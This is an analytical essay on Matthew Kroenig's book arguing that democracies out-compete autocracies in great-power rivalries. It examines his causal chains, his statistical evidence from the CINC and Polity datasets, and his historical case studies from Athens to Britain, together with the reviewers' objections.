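# Matthew Kroenig's "The Return of Great Power Rivalry" and its claim that democracies out-innovate autocracies

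## What does the book argue, and what does it advise?

In *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (Oxford University Press, March 2020), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig asks why some states keep a leading place in the world for generations while others do not. He attributes the difference to their form of government, arguing that democratic institutions help states gain power and win long rivalries with autocracies. This claim can be called the democratic advantage thesis. Based on it, he predicts that the United States will remain the leading state for the foreseeable future.

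Kroenig is a professor at Georgetown University and a strategist at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. He held posts in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies under Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump, according to the biography in NSI's *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020), a summary of a talk he gave on the book. He also advised the Republican presidential campaigns of Mitt Romney, Scott Walker and Marco Rubio.

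Kroenig was responding to pessimism about democracy. In his National Interest review, *Does Great-Power Competition Favor Autocracies?*, US Army Special Forces officer Sam Wilkins recalled that the columnist Thomas Friedman had wondered in 2010 what America could do if it were China for a day. That pessimism deepened after Russian interference in the 2016 election and again with the coronavirus pandemic. In a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Kroenig traces some of it to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which many people abroad asked whether China had the better system. The Atlantic Council quotes his response from an April 2020 article in The Atlantic: "The faith in autocratic ascendance and democratic decline is contrary to historical fact."

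Kroenig sketched most of the argument five years before the book, in a 2015 essay for The National Interest called *Why Democracies Dominate*. The essay starts with Polybius, who credited Rome's conquests to its constitution, Montesquieu, who blamed Rome's decline on the loss of the republic, and Machiavelli, who held that cities grow in territory and wealth only when they are free. The book expands the essay into fourteen chapters. Two set out the theory and the case against it, eight cover statistics and seven historical rivalries from Athens to the Cold War, three assess Russia, China and the United States, and the last advises American leaders.

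### From institutions to power

Kroenig defines democracy as a system in which voters choose officeholders in competitive, popular elections. Other scholars had already found that such systems do better in particular fields, such as economic growth or war. In his slides for *The Return of Great Power Rivalry*, Kroenig says nobody had combined these findings into a theory of great powers, the few states strong enough to shape world politics in their era. A great power needs economic, diplomatic and military strength, and he traces a causal chain from democratic institutions to each.

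Kroenig's economic argument starts from the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who distinguish inclusive institutions, meaning rules that open the economy and government to many people, from extractive ones, which reserve the benefits for a few. In a 2015 essay, Kroenig argues that elections lead to inclusive rules because leaders drawn from a broad section of society have reason to protect its economic interests. Limits on the executive also make a promise to respect private property believable, so people invest and plan ahead. The economy then grows faster, and Kroenig adopts the international relations scholar Robert Gilpin's idea that differences in growth rates decide which great powers rise and which fall. He adds that democracies trade more freely and that open societies innovate more. The claim about innovation is the part of the theory most relevant to technology.

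The same limits affect borrowing. An autocrat can default on the national debt at will, but an elected executive has to reckon with a legislature, courts and politically influential creditors, so lenders charge democracies less. Cheap credit lets a state pay for a war or an arms buildup beyond its ordinary revenue and spread the cost over many years, without sharply raising taxes during the fighting. Kroenig's main example is the Dutch Republic of the seventeenth century. In an interview with the lawyer Robert Amsterdam, *Departures Podcast with Matthew Kroenig* (2020), he extended the point to financial centers. He said that Venice, Amsterdam, London and New York all grew up in relatively open states because a financial system needs money to move freely across borders, and autocrats dislike allowing such free movement.

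Skilled people also move, mostly from autocracies to freer countries. Wilkins notes that Kroenig counts this inflow as an American strength but does not discuss restrictive immigration policies such as the Trump administration's 2017 travel ban. The benefit comes from openness to immigrants, which elections do not guarantee, because a fully democratic country can vote to keep foreigners out.

In diplomacy, Kroenig argues that democratic leaders abandon allies less often because doing so risks their reputation at home as well as abroad, and that their alliances therefore grow larger and last longer. He also cites research that democracies are more likely to keep their international commitments. Finally, he holds that a strong democracy provokes less balancing, in which states band together against a power that frightens them. According to his slides, the United States and its more than thirty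 rich, well-governed allies account for 59 percent of world GDP, and no coalition has formed against it. China has one formal ally, North Korea, and faces balancing coalitions in Asia.

Kroenig's military argument begins with the decision to go to war. Information flows more freely in a democracy, and a leader who must face voters avoids wars that look unwinnable. Kroenig reports that democracies have won over 76 percent of their wars since 1815, compared with 47 percent for autocracies. An autocrat fears his own people and soldiers as well as foreign enemies, so he often resorts to coup-proofing, measures that protect him from the army but tend to make it fight less well. For instance, he may promote officers for loyalty or forbid junior commanders to act on their own judgment. An elected government can trust its officers and direct its forces against foreign enemies.

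Sparta is the most vivid example. Its citizens lived off the labor of the helots, an enslaved population that might revolt whenever the army marched away. Wilkins repeats Kroenig's point that Spartan campaigns could not exceed forty days because of this risk. Kroenig saw the same distrust in China in 2020. He wrote that Beijing had owned submarines able to carry nuclear missiles since 1986 but resisted sending them out fully armed because it did not trust its officers with the weapons. Without their missiles, the submarines could not deter an attack. He also observed that China and Russia both spent more on domestic security than on their armed forces, while the United States spent twice as much on its armed forces as on domestic security.

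Kroenig argues that a state's power comes from its domestic politics. In the talk that NSI summarized, he called economic, diplomatic and military strength simply manifestations of a state's political institutions. This breaks with realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by how much power each of them has. Realists generally take that power as given and treat domestic politics as a detail. Kroenig's claim is a strong one, since states also draw power from population, geography and natural resources, which political institutions don't create.

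Kroenig's slides list another rival view beside realism. Political scientists such as Jessica Weeks accept that institutions matter but doubt that the distinction between democracy and autocracy is the important one. In some autocracies, a party or a military elite can punish a leader who blunders, and those states choose their wars about as well as democracies do. Personalist regimes, in which one person holds power and nobody can punish mistakes, choose poorly. If this is right, any effective check on the ruler would produce much of what Kroenig credits to elections. His thesis would then predict little about a rivalry between a democracy and a well-organized party state, but a good deal about what happens when one man takes control of a party state.

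### What autocracies might do better

Kroenig devotes a chapter to the case for autocracy. It holds that autocrats can decide quickly and boldly, and can plan for decades because no election interrupts them. They can also keep secrets, deceive opponents and ignore legal or moral limits that would stop a democratic government. Some admirers add that autocratic politics is cleaner and more efficient than democratic politics.

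Kroenig responds to the objection that autocracies can act faster by arguing that bold decisions are often big mistakes. Democracies make such mistakes too, and he cites the Athenian expedition to Sicily and the American war in Vietnam. But the checks that slow democratic government also give critics a chance to force a change of course, which an autocrat's subjects seldom have. He draws on Machiavelli, who thought that the people make fewer and smaller errors than a prince and that their errors are easier to correct.

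Autocracies' long-term planning looks less impressive when it serves the regime rather than the nation. On Amsterdam's podcast, Kroenig said that Xi Jinping appeared to put the Communist Party's control of the economy ahead of growth, and Wilkins concluded that autocracies put the regime's security before the nation's. Democracies can plan further ahead than their election calendars suggest because, as Kroenig argued in 2015, reliable alliances make long-range strategy safer. The theory also implies that secrecy and freedom from law have a drawback, since lenders and allies cannot fully believe the promises of a ruler whom no court can bind. On clean government, Kroenig points to Russia, which has corrupt institutions and an economy he described as smaller than Italy's.

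These answers are persuasive about autocracies on average, but weaker for an autocracy whose rulers know the dangers and try to limit them. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) reports that many observers in the 1990s expected Chinese growth to stall at middle income, for reasons much like Kroenig's, and finds the challenge from China far greater than the leading liberal countries had envisioned.

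### The advice and the argument over restraint

Kroenig advises the United States to repair its institutions at home, since he sees them as the source of its strength. According to Patrick Porter, a professor of international security at the University of Birmingham who reviewed the book in The American Conservative's *Democracy Always Prevails in Great Power Competition*, Kroenig also warns Americans against referenda, with the reckless votes of the Athenian assembly in mind. Abroad, Kroenig wants the United States to compete actively with both Russia and China, and to revive and defend the "rules-based international order", the institutions and alliances that it built with its partners after 1945. He thinks the leaders in Moscow and Beijing face a harder choice. On his theory, they can build lasting power only by opening their political systems, but they could lose their positions if they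 do.

Wilkins found the foreign policy half of the book's advice hard to reconcile with its thesis, and questioned why a state that wins long rivalries by staying democratic at home should spend its wealth and military strength abroad. A state with a built-in advantage seems to have reason to be patient, yet Kroenig warns in the closing pages that a third world war is possible and that the risk is growing. Wilkins also reminded readers that Kroenig is hawkish. In 2012, shortly after advising the Pentagon on Iran, Kroenig published an article titled "Time to Attack Iran" in Foreign Affairs.

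Kroenig replies that an autocracy can be deeply flawed and still dangerous. In his slides, he refers to "serious threats" from "second-rate powers". This answers part of the objection, because the thesis concerns who comes out ahead over decades, and a state that is slowly falling behind can do terrible damage in the meantime. As Mark Lagon observed in his review for The American Interest, American military strength did not stop Russia from entering Georgia and Ukraine, or China from building outposts in the South China Sea. War can also redistribute power much faster than growth does. In his 2015 essay, Kroenig cites Germany, which held 20 percent of world power in 1941 and 8 percent in 1945, by a standard index of national resources. So a country can be confident about the long run and still have reason to arm itself. The reply does not settle how much activism is enough. A reader could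 accept every link in the three chains and still conclude that the United States should deter attacks, keep its allies and otherwise wait for its rivals to fall behind.

Porter argues that a country that believes its democracy destines it to win may pick fights unwisely and squander its power. He adds that long rivalries may damage democracy itself. Kroenig notes that democratic norms weakened in republics such as Rome and Venice, and Porter asks whether frequent war was partly to blame. If it was, the two parts of Kroenig's advice conflict, because competing vigorously abroad would weaken the institutions he wants to repair at home.

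Kroenig concedes on his last page that a democratic China would be more cooperative, but his theory implies that it would also be stronger and might take over world leadership. The 2015 essay had already suggested that Washington had reason to fear a democratic transition in China. Lagon called this troubling but still thought the choice was easy, and that the United States should side with democratization on grounds of both interest and ethics.

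### If American democracy weakens

Kroenig's forecast for the United States assumes that it stays democratic. Lagon wrote in 2020 that if American democracy eroded past a certain threshold, the question of whether a democracy can outlast Russia and China would be "merely academic". In *The Death of the Democratic Advantage?*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2022) argued that most explanations of the democratic advantage rest on democracies' ability to make credible commitments and to provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as defense or sound infrastructure. He argued that populism had eroded both abilities and that China's rise threatened a third source of the advantage, the benefit that each democracy draws from having many others in the world.

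Events since then have made the question urgent. Drezner (2025) reported in February of that year that the Polity project no longer classed the United States as a democracy. Kroenig uses Polity's ratings of political systems, which run from −10 to +10, in his own statistics. One downgrade proves little, since the American score also dropped in 2020 and recovered by 2024, but other scholars have reached similar conclusions by other methods. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, judge that the country has descended into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections continue but the government abuses its power to tilt them. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems worldwide, call the change the most dramatic decline in American history in their *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

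In *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* (2026), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace does not set out to test Kroenig, but his evidence follows the three causal chains in Kroenig's argument. Arbitrary use of the law makes the United States less attractive to foreign capital and talent. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom have de-emphasized their security and economic ties with Washington. The administration has cut the staff of the National Security Council by about 80 percent, and career officials fear punishment for candid advice. Carothers thinks the decision to strike Iran in February 2026 suffered as a result, since the White House had apparently not analyzed in depth how Iran might respond, for example by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Kroenig expects autocracies to make such poorly informed decisions about war.

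Carothers says no definitive answer is available yet, and he describes signs of weakening without measuring a loss of power. It is also hard to separate the decay of institutions from the choices of a president who distrusts alliances anyway. Still, Kroenig warned that political decline at home could bring failure abroad, and if Carothers is right, the damage is appearing where Kroenig's theory predicts. That would support the theory but weaken Kroenig's confident forecast that the United States will stay on top.

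One of Carothers's findings does count against the theory. He argues that severe polarization makes foreign policy shift sharply each time the presidency changes hands. Barack Obama concluded a nuclear agreement with Iran, Donald Trump abandoned it, Joe Biden tried to revive the talks, and Trump in his second term went to war and then returned to negotiation. A country can behave this way while its elections remain free and fair, and the elections themselves produce the reversals. Wilkins complained in 2020 that Kroenig dismissed the American exit from the Iran deal as a policy difference with allies. The theory's diplomatic argument depends on voters punishing a leader who breaks the country's word, but in a polarized democracy half of them may reward that leader.

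### Reception

Reviews of the book ranged from enthusiastic to skeptical. The Jerusalem Post's reviewer called it "marvelous" and hoped it would be translated into as many languages as possible. Lagon thought Kroenig had answered an important question "richly if not irrefutably". Wilkins welcomed a "much-needed lesson" in the hard power of democracies but disliked the book's triumphal tone, which made victory sound inevitable. Porter admired the book's boldness but found so many exceptions in its historical chapters that he reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a democracy entering a great power rivalry should be "more apprehensive than adventurous".

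## What do the statistics show, and which states count as democracies?

Kroenig combines two datasets that political scientists often use. He measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which gives each state's share of world power on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the Polity scores for political systems. He matches the two for all states from 1815 to 2010 and reports in his slides for NSI that democracies hold more power than autocracies.

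| | Democracies | Autocracies | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at least 1 percent of world power | 28% | 20% | all states of that type |
| Rank as a major power | 16% | 7% | all states of that type |
| Hold first place | 84% | 16% | years |

The lead in the bottom row looks enormous partly because that row uses a different kind of percentage. The 28 percent is a share of all democracies, and the other 72 percent of them hold less than 1 percent of world power. The 84 and 16 percent divide the years by which type of state ranked first, so they add up to 100. The significance of the 84 percent depends on how common democracies were. If a third of all states had been democracies, chance alone would put one in first place about a third of the time, and 84 percent would be striking, but it would mean much less if most states had been democracies.

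The years are also not independent evidence, because a country that is first in one year will usually be first in the next, for the same reasons. Eighty-four percent of 196 years is about 165, and Britain and the United States account for practically all of them, so the 165 years amount to two long runs of success. When the United States overtook Britain, one democracy replaced another, which is not evidence of how democracies fare against autocracies. The comparison of major powers has the same weakness in a milder form. Patrick Porter wrote in The American Conservative that the odds look favorable but that, with so small a group, "you wouldn't bet your house on it".

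Kroenig's 2015 essay for The National Interest describes a better test, which covers many more countries and measures democracy before the change in power it is supposed to cause. He reported a strong correlation between a state's level of democracy and the growth of its share of world power over the following decade. He also linked growth, credit, alliances and performance in war to later changes in power. His comparison of the United States and Russia is less convincing. The American share of world power rose from about 4 percent in 1816 to 14 percent in 2007, while Russia's fell from 16 percent to 4. But Russia lost about half of the Soviet population when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States spent much of the nineteenth century expanding across a continent.

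Strong states may also become more democratic because they are strong. In *Democracy and International Conflict*, Vesperoni and Wärneryd (2016) built a model in which a flat income tax pays for the army and all citizens benefit equally from the territory it controls. Poorer voters pay less for each addition to the army, so they want a larger one. A rich elite can therefore commit the country to higher military spending by giving poorer people the vote. If the country is already the stronger one, its rival responds by spending less, and the elite gains. In the two-country version of the model, the weaker state's elite prefers a narrow electorate.

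Vesperoni and Wärneryd support the model with case studies from Britain, France and the United States. They quote Benjamin Disraeli, who said in 1872 that the Reform Act of 1867 rested on confidence that working-class voters wanted to maintain the empire. A politician's speech five years later is weak evidence of motive, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the same reforms to the elite's fear of revolution. In the model, a wider electorate still makes a country stronger, so democracy keeps an advantage. But if the model is right, a simple correlation overstates how much of a state's power comes from democracy.

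### What CINC measures

The political scientist J. David Singer and his colleagues designed CINC for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflict. CINC is the unweighted average of a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with a tenth of the world total on every item scores 0.1.

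None of the index's six items directly measures credit, alliances or the quality of officers, which are central to Kroenig's explanation of why democracies win. The index counts steel production but not advanced technology, so a better microchip raises a state's score only if it affects one of the six items, such as energy use. Because the index measures size and mobilization, a government that devotes its economy to a huge army looks strong even if it is exhausting the country.

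Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, judged CINC the least effective of the four measures they compared. They found that it "grossly exaggerates" Soviet power before 1990, mainly because Moscow spent heavily on its military. CINC also shows China overtaking the United States in 1995, which few observers would accept. Its scores are also harder to compare over long periods because each is a share of a world total, so a state's score can change simply because other countries enter or leave the dataset.

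These faults probably explain the 16 percent of years (about 31 of 196) in which an autocracy came first. If China led from 1995 to 2010, that accounts for 16 of them, and the other 15 or so fit the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. This is an inference from the dates, but if it is right, it is awkward for Kroenig, because by the index he chose, an autocracy had already been the world's leading power for 16 years when his data ended.

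Kroenig's 2015 essay obscures this by saying that China had held 19 percent of world power in 1860 and had still not regained its nineteenth-century level. Yet the CINC figures for 2007, which match the shares he gives for the United States and Russia, put China at 19.9 percent, the highest score in the world, and the United States at 14.2 percent.

Kroenig could fairly answer that the index is wrong and the United States was still ahead, and other measures support him. Fisunoglu and colleagues found that the Soviet Union's total GDP, adjusted for local prices, never came close to that of the United States, and that China's passed it only around 2015. Kroenig rejects this price adjustment as a guide to global influence, and without it China had not passed the United States at all. When they weighted GDP by a government's ability to raise taxes and mobilize its people, China nearly matched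 the United States around 2019. On any of these measures, the United States would lead throughout the last decades of Kroenig's data, and the democratic share of years would rise above 84 percent.

The most obvious errors in CINC work against Kroenig's thesis, but he cannot discard the index for recent China and keep it everywhere else. Using total GDP instead would also change the nineteenth-century results, because a vast, poor empire such as Qing China has a large total output, while measures based on coal and iron favor industrial Britain.

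### The undefeated record

Kroenig's other evidence on leading states is a list of system leaders, the states that scholars judge to have been the most powerful of their time. He credits it to the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson, writing in 1985:

- the Dutch Republic, 1609–1713
- Great Britain, 1714–1945
- the United States, from 1945

All three were among the most open states of their day. On this basis, Kroenig boasts in the book that "it is hard to argue with an undefeated record of four centuries and counting," a line Sam Wilkins quotes in The National Interest.

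The list covers four centuries but has only three entries and two handovers, both from one relatively open state to another. It also starts in 1609, which leaves out Portugal, a monarchy. Thompson's later work with George Modelski on sea power goes back to 1494 and treats Portugal as the first leader.

The list also conflicts with CINC, although Kroenig presents the two as separate support for the same conclusion. If the inference about the 31 autocratic years is right, CINC ranks the Soviet Union first during part of the Cold War, when the list has the United States.

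### Which states count as democracies?

Both kinds of evidence depend on which states are labeled democracies, and several reviewers objected to those labels. The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Joshua Shifrinson argued that Athens, Rome, Venice and the Dutch Republic do not meet the book's definition, which requires competitive, popular elections. Athens filled most offices by lot. Rome weighted its most important votes toward the rich, Venice came to reserve its Great Council for noble families, and small circles of wealthy townsmen governed the Dutch cities. Without these four, the book's historical chapters have no democratic winner before Britain.

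Porter raised the same problem for the modern data. Kroenig codes Britain as a democracy from 1816, sixteen years before the Great Reform Act began to widen its narrow electorate. Yet he treats imperial Germany as Britain's semi-authoritarian opposite, although more of its men could vote and its government needed the elected legislature to approve war credits. Kroenig's ranking can be defended on the limits to executive power, though not on the breadth of the vote. A British cabinet needed the support of Parliament, while a German chancellor answered to the emperor.

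How Britain is classified has a large effect on the statistics. If Britain held first place in CINC from 1815 until well after 1867, counting it as a democracy only from 1832 reclassifies 17 years as non-democratic and lowers the democratic share of leading years from 84 percent to about 75 percent. Counting it only from the Reform Act of 1867, which gave many working-class men the vote, lowers the share to about 58 percent. Democracies would still lead more often than not, but most of their margin would be gone.

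Kroenig replies that democracy is a matter of degree and that a state need only be more open than its rivals. He had conceded in 2015 that his leading states might not qualify as full democracies today, noting that the Utrecht sodomy trials hardly fit modern ideas of civil liberty. A relative standard is a reasonable way to compare distant centuries, since no state before the twentieth century would pass a modern test. It also suits the Polity scale, which has 21 steps. But it changes the thesis from a claim about democracies to a claim that the more open of two rivals tends to win, so cases in which neither side was a democracy can now count against it.

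Shifrinson offers a counterexample from 1870, when France went to war with Prussia. Napoleon III had taken power in a coup, but he had loosened his rule during the 1860s and accepted a more parliamentary constitution that spring. Prussia still weighted votes by the taxes people paid. France was arguably the more open state, yet Prussia and its German allies crushed it. Kroenig could answer that the gap in openness was small and that his thesis concerns long rivalries, which a single war does not settle. France, by then a republic, was on the winning side in 1918. But it needed powerful allies to win, and the less open state had been the stronger of the two for more than forty years after 1870.

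The Soviet Union is a harder case. Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship and held partly competitive elections in 1989, and the state dissolved two years later. If greater openness brings greater power, Soviet power should have grown. Kroenig answers by comparing Russia in the 1990s with other countries, but Shifrinson's objection is about how the Soviet Union's own power changed as it opened up. Russia could have been weaker than its more democratic rivals, as the theory predicts, and still have lost power by liberalizing.

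A stronger defense would be that decades of autocracy had ruined the Soviet economy and that Gorbachev's reforms exposed the damage. Some of the fall in CINC would also reflect the earlier exaggeration of Soviet strength. On this view, democratic institutions help a state only after they are established, and the transition can be ruinous. That fits the evidence better, but it makes Kroenig's message to Moscow and Beijing less attractive, because their leaders would be risking the state as well as their own jobs.

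Judging countries by relative openness also makes it hard to tell when a democracy has declined too far. Polity gave the United States +10 in 2015, according to the Pew Research Center, and Vesperoni and Wärneryd report a score of −7 for China in 2012. The American score is now 0. If China's rating has not changed, the United States is still the more open country, but the gap has shrunk from 17 points to 7. Kroenig's reply gives no way to tell whether a 7-point gap is enough.

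### Elections or liberalism?

Shifrinson suggests that the real cause may be liberalism, meaning limits on the state, secure property and freedom to trade and speak, and that elections may have little to do with it. Liberalism and elections usually go together today, but they did not in much of the history Kroenig covers. The Dutch Republic and eighteenth-century Britain protected merchants and restrained their rulers but allowed very few people to vote, so they look like better examples of liberal government than of democracy.

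For his claim that democracies borrow cheaply, Kroenig relies on Schultz and Weingast's *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), which attributes lenders' trust to liberal institutions. A parliament full of wealthy creditors can earn that trust without a popular vote, and might do so more reliably than one elected by taxpayers who would prefer not to repay the debt.

A correlation between Polity scores and power could come from elections, from limits on rulers, or from both, because the scores combine the two. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the scores and sets the threshold for democracy at +6, rates how a country chooses its executive, how far other institutions constrain that executive, and how open political competition is. It does not rate the share of adults who can vote. In January 2025 the center still rated American elections as competitive, the top mark, but it gave the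 constraints on the president the lowest possible mark, "Unlimited Executive Authority". This severe judgment helped lower the overall score to 0.

Kroenig can reply that elections keep a government liberal over time, because rulers whom nobody can remove eventually go after property and critics. This is plausible and would explain why liberal autocracies are rare. But it gives elections an indirect role and changes what the thesis predicts. An autocracy that protected investors and let scientists argue freely could enjoy much of the democratic advantage while its restraint lasted, and a country could lose that advantage if it kept holding elections but its president was no longer bound by the law.

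## Do the case histories show that democracy caused the victories?

A correlation between democracy and power doesn't explain how an assembly or a parliament helps a state win a war. Kroenig devotes nearly a third of the book to seven historical rivalries meant to explain this. In his slides for NSI, he calls them "paired comparisons" because each compares a relatively open state with more autocratic rivals to see which came out ahead. The dates below come from the slides, and the page counts are based on the book's table of contents.

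| More open state | Rivals | Dates | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Persia, Sparta | 499–404 BC | 10 |
| Roman Republic | Carthage, Macedon | 496–146 BC | 16 |
| Venice | Byzantine Empire, Milan | 697–1559 | 12 |
| Dutch Republic | Spain | 1568–1713 | 14 |
| Great Britain | France, then Germany (two chapters) | 1688–1945 | 25 |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1945–1991 | about 16 |

The Saltzman Institute's *Book Talk*, an announcement of an event on the book, presents these as the seven most important rivalries between democracies and autocracies in history. Kroenig had few to choose from. As HotAir's *Liberal democracy's advantage in addressing COVID-19* (2020) points out, democracies were rare until the second half of the twentieth century, and they make up only about 35 percent of the observations in his modern data. (Their 84 percent of years in first place is therefore well above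 their share of states.)

Choosing the most important rivalries favors open states that survived long enough to become important. The case histories omit Florence, Machiavelli's own republic. Patrick Porter recalls in The American Conservative that Machiavelli came to see how France, Germany and Spain had ruined the city despite its excellent constitution. They also omit Poland-Lithuania, whose nobles elected their king and sat in a powerful parliament. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it up between 1772 and 1795. A fair count of how open states fare against autocracies would include those that lost early.

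A chapter from NDU Press (2020) uses a different list, with four rivalries since 1780 chosen for their resemblance to the present: Britain's with France, Germany and the United States, and America's with Japan. Kroenig leaves out the rivalry with Japan, which would have given him another democratic victory, so his omissions do not all favor his argument.

Kroenig also says that every democratic great power in the book "became a democracy before it became a great power" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Will the US or China rule the future?*). If so, great-power status cannot have first made these states democratic. But a third factor, such as a good harbor, could have encouraged both open government and wealth. Murariu and Anglitoiu (2023), who study Genoa and Venice, argue that sea power and open societies probably strengthen each other. In that case, knowing which came first does little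 to show that one caused the other.

### Athens and Sparta

The rise of Athens fits Kroenig's theory well. According to Pritchard's *Athenian Democracy at War*, the city became a democracy in 508 BC, helped to repel the Persians, built a naval empire, and by the 450s was the superpower of the eastern Mediterranean. *Democracy and War in Ancient Athens and Today* describes how democracy contributed. Leading men competed for the approval of ordinary citizens, which produced a pro-war culture in which more Athenians joined the forces and voted for war. Rigorous debate reduced the danger of this militarism. Democracy also made military reform easier and gave generals, soldiers and sailors more initiative.

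Yet Athens lost the Peloponnesian War of 431–404 BC to Sparta. Kroenig blames direct democracy. In 415 BC the assembly voted to send a fleet to Sicily to help an ally, and within two years Athens had lost nearly the whole force. Kroenig, quoted in David Goldman's *Misunderestimating China* in Law & Liberty, calls the expedition the blunder that most harmed the Athenian war effort, and compares the vote on the number of ships to an online referendum on how many American troops to send to Afghanistan.

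The historian Thucydides, who lived through the war, supports part of this. The general Nicias opposed the expedition and tried to deter the assembly by describing the enormous force it would need. The assembly voted him everything he asked for, so the debate increased what Athens stood to lose.

Goldman argues that Kroenig's explanation commits the "True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a general claim by declaring that any exception is not a genuine case. On this reading, Kroenig counts Athens as a democracy while it is rising but as the wrong sort of democracy once it falls. Kroenig answers that a republic with checks and balances would have been less likely to make the same mistake. His 2015 essay in The National Interest had already distinguished "mob rule" from the mixed republics that classical writers admired, so he did not invent the distinction to defend his claim about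 Athens.

If direct democracy is not the kind of government the theory describes, however, Kroenig cannot count Athens's rise as evidence for it, because the assembly that voted for the Sicilian expedition was also the sovereign body during that rise. Representative governments also make mistakes like the Sicilian expedition, as his own example of Vietnam shows.

It is also doubtful that Sicily decided the war. Levy, another of the book's reviewers, notes that about ten more years of fighting followed, and points to the plague, the rival alliances and Persian money as other causes. The plague broke out in 430 BC and killed perhaps a quarter of the population, including Pericles, the city's leading statesman. Persian money mattered most at the end. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, the war moved to the coast of Anatolia after 413 BC, and diplomacy between Sparta, Athens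 and Persia became almost as important there as the fighting. Sparta had been a land power with little cash. Persian subsidies allowed it to build a fleet, replace the ships it lost and destroy the Athenian navy in 405 BC.

Two of these causes count against the theory. Kroenig expects democracies to have more money in a long war and more loyal allies, but an autocracy paid for the winning fleet, and many of the cities under Athenian rule revolted after the disaster in Sicily. He also expects a strong democracy to provoke less balancing, but Thucydides thought that fear of growing Athenian power drove Sparta to war. Athens had turned its alliance into an empire held by force, and its democratic government did not reassure the cities that paid tribute.

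Kroenig's view of direct democracy has better support in the last years of the war. *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)* (Carugati and Ober 2024) describes this decade as one in which the democracy broke down and then revived. An oligarchic coup interrupted it in 411 BC. After the democracy was restored, the assembly condemned the generals who had just won the battle of Arginusae for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors, and Athens executed six of them. Athens was short of experienced commanders when it lost its fleet the following year.

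Porter objects that Kroenig "lowers the bar" by crediting Athens with a good run of about a century. A state that loses everything to its main rival is poor evidence that states of its kind win. But how well Athens supports Kroenig's claim depends heavily on where the account ends. Kroenig's dates end with the surrender in 404 BC, but Athens was a democracy again within a year and led a new naval league by the 370s. Sparta's supremacy collapsed in 371 BC, when Thebes, then also a democracy, defeated its army and went on to free many of the helots. An account ending in 371 BC would support Kroenig's claim much better, while one ending in 338 BC, when the king of Macedon beat Athens and Thebes together, would support it less.

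### Rome, Venice and the Dutch Republic

Reviewers have argued less about Rome, but the Greek historian Polybius, one of Kroenig's favorite authorities, complicates the case. Polybius admired both the Roman and the Carthaginian constitutions. He thought that by Hannibal's time the common people had gained the most influence in Carthage, while the Senate still had the most in Rome, and that Rome won partly because its best men made the decisions. This fits Kroenig's preference for restrained republics over popular assemblies, but not his description of Carthage as the autocratic side.

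Venice grew rich as a trading republic, and then in the 1290s it restricted seats on its Great Council to noble families. Kroenig considers this a mistake that eventually weakened the city. Porter replies that Venice kept rising afterward, so any damage was "very slow". Venice defeated Genoa in 1380, conquered much of the Italian mainland in the early 1400s and acquired Cyprus in 1489.

Such a long delay does not refute Kroenig, because institutions may take generations to affect power. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose economics he borrows, offer a plausible mechanism. In earlier Venice, a young merchant without capital could travel with a rich investor's goods and keep a share of the profit, and newcomers who prospered this way entered politics. After the closure, the established families gradually shut newcomers out of the best trade. But if a bad institution can take two centuries to do visible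 harm, almost any later decline will seem to confirm the theory. Kroenig would have to show that trade weakened because newcomers were excluded, and that Portugal's sea route to India and the growth of Ottoman power do not explain the decline better.

The Ottoman Empire was the most dangerous autocracy Venice faced, yet it is missing from the chapter's title, and the dates in the slides stop in 1559. The text does emphasize Venice's naval victory at Lepanto in 1571 as part of a Christian coalition. Porter counters with Venice's defeats in Cyprus, Crete, the Balkans and the Peloponnese. Kroenig points to the plague of 1629–31, which killed perhaps a third of the city's people, but many of the Ottoman victories came earlier, and the Ottomans also suffered plagues. Kroenig also notes that Venice was prone to disease because it was an open trading city, and Porter counts this as a disadvantage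 of openness.

The slides also list Genoa among Venice's rivals. Genoa was a maritime republic too, so Venice's victory over it cannot show that open states beat closed ones.

Kroenig presents the Dutch revolt as a small republic's victory over the Spanish Empire. Goldman considers the revolt a minor part of a larger struggle between the French Bourbons and the Habsburgs of Austria and Spain, which Kroenig leaves out. The omission matters because Spain was also fighting France when it recognized Dutch independence in 1648, and a monarchy, Louis XIV's France, replaced Spain as the strongest power on land. The Dutch borrowed more cheaply than the Spanish crown, which defaulted repeatedly, and this supports Kroenig's argument about credit. But Porter is right that it is hard to separate the effects of Dutch government from those of Dutch wealth and access to the sea.

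### Britain against France and Germany

Kroenig attributes Napoleon's early victories to France's republican character and to the *levée en masse*, the mass conscription of 1793. Goldman objects that Napoleon had ruled alone since 1799 and won his greatest victories, at Austerlitz in 1805 and Jena in 1806, after crowning himself emperor. Half of the army that marched into Russia in 1812 was foreign. Goldman thinks Napoleon's soldiers fought out of personal ambition, which an emperor could reward as well as a republic could.

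The best defense of Kroenig is that Napoleon inherited the revolution's army, with its officers promoted for talent, and then wasted it, notably by invading Russia, because nobody could restrain him. His victories are still a problem for the theory, because they show that an autocrat can take over a republic's military innovations and use them very successfully for a decade.

Britain's rivalry with France from 1688 to 1815 is the strongest case in Kroenig's book. Schultz and Weingast use it in *The Democratic Advantage* to explore how liberal institutions give a state cheaper credit. Britain helped defeat Napoleon by using some of the money it borrowed to subsidize three autocracies, Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose armies did most of the fighting against him on land.

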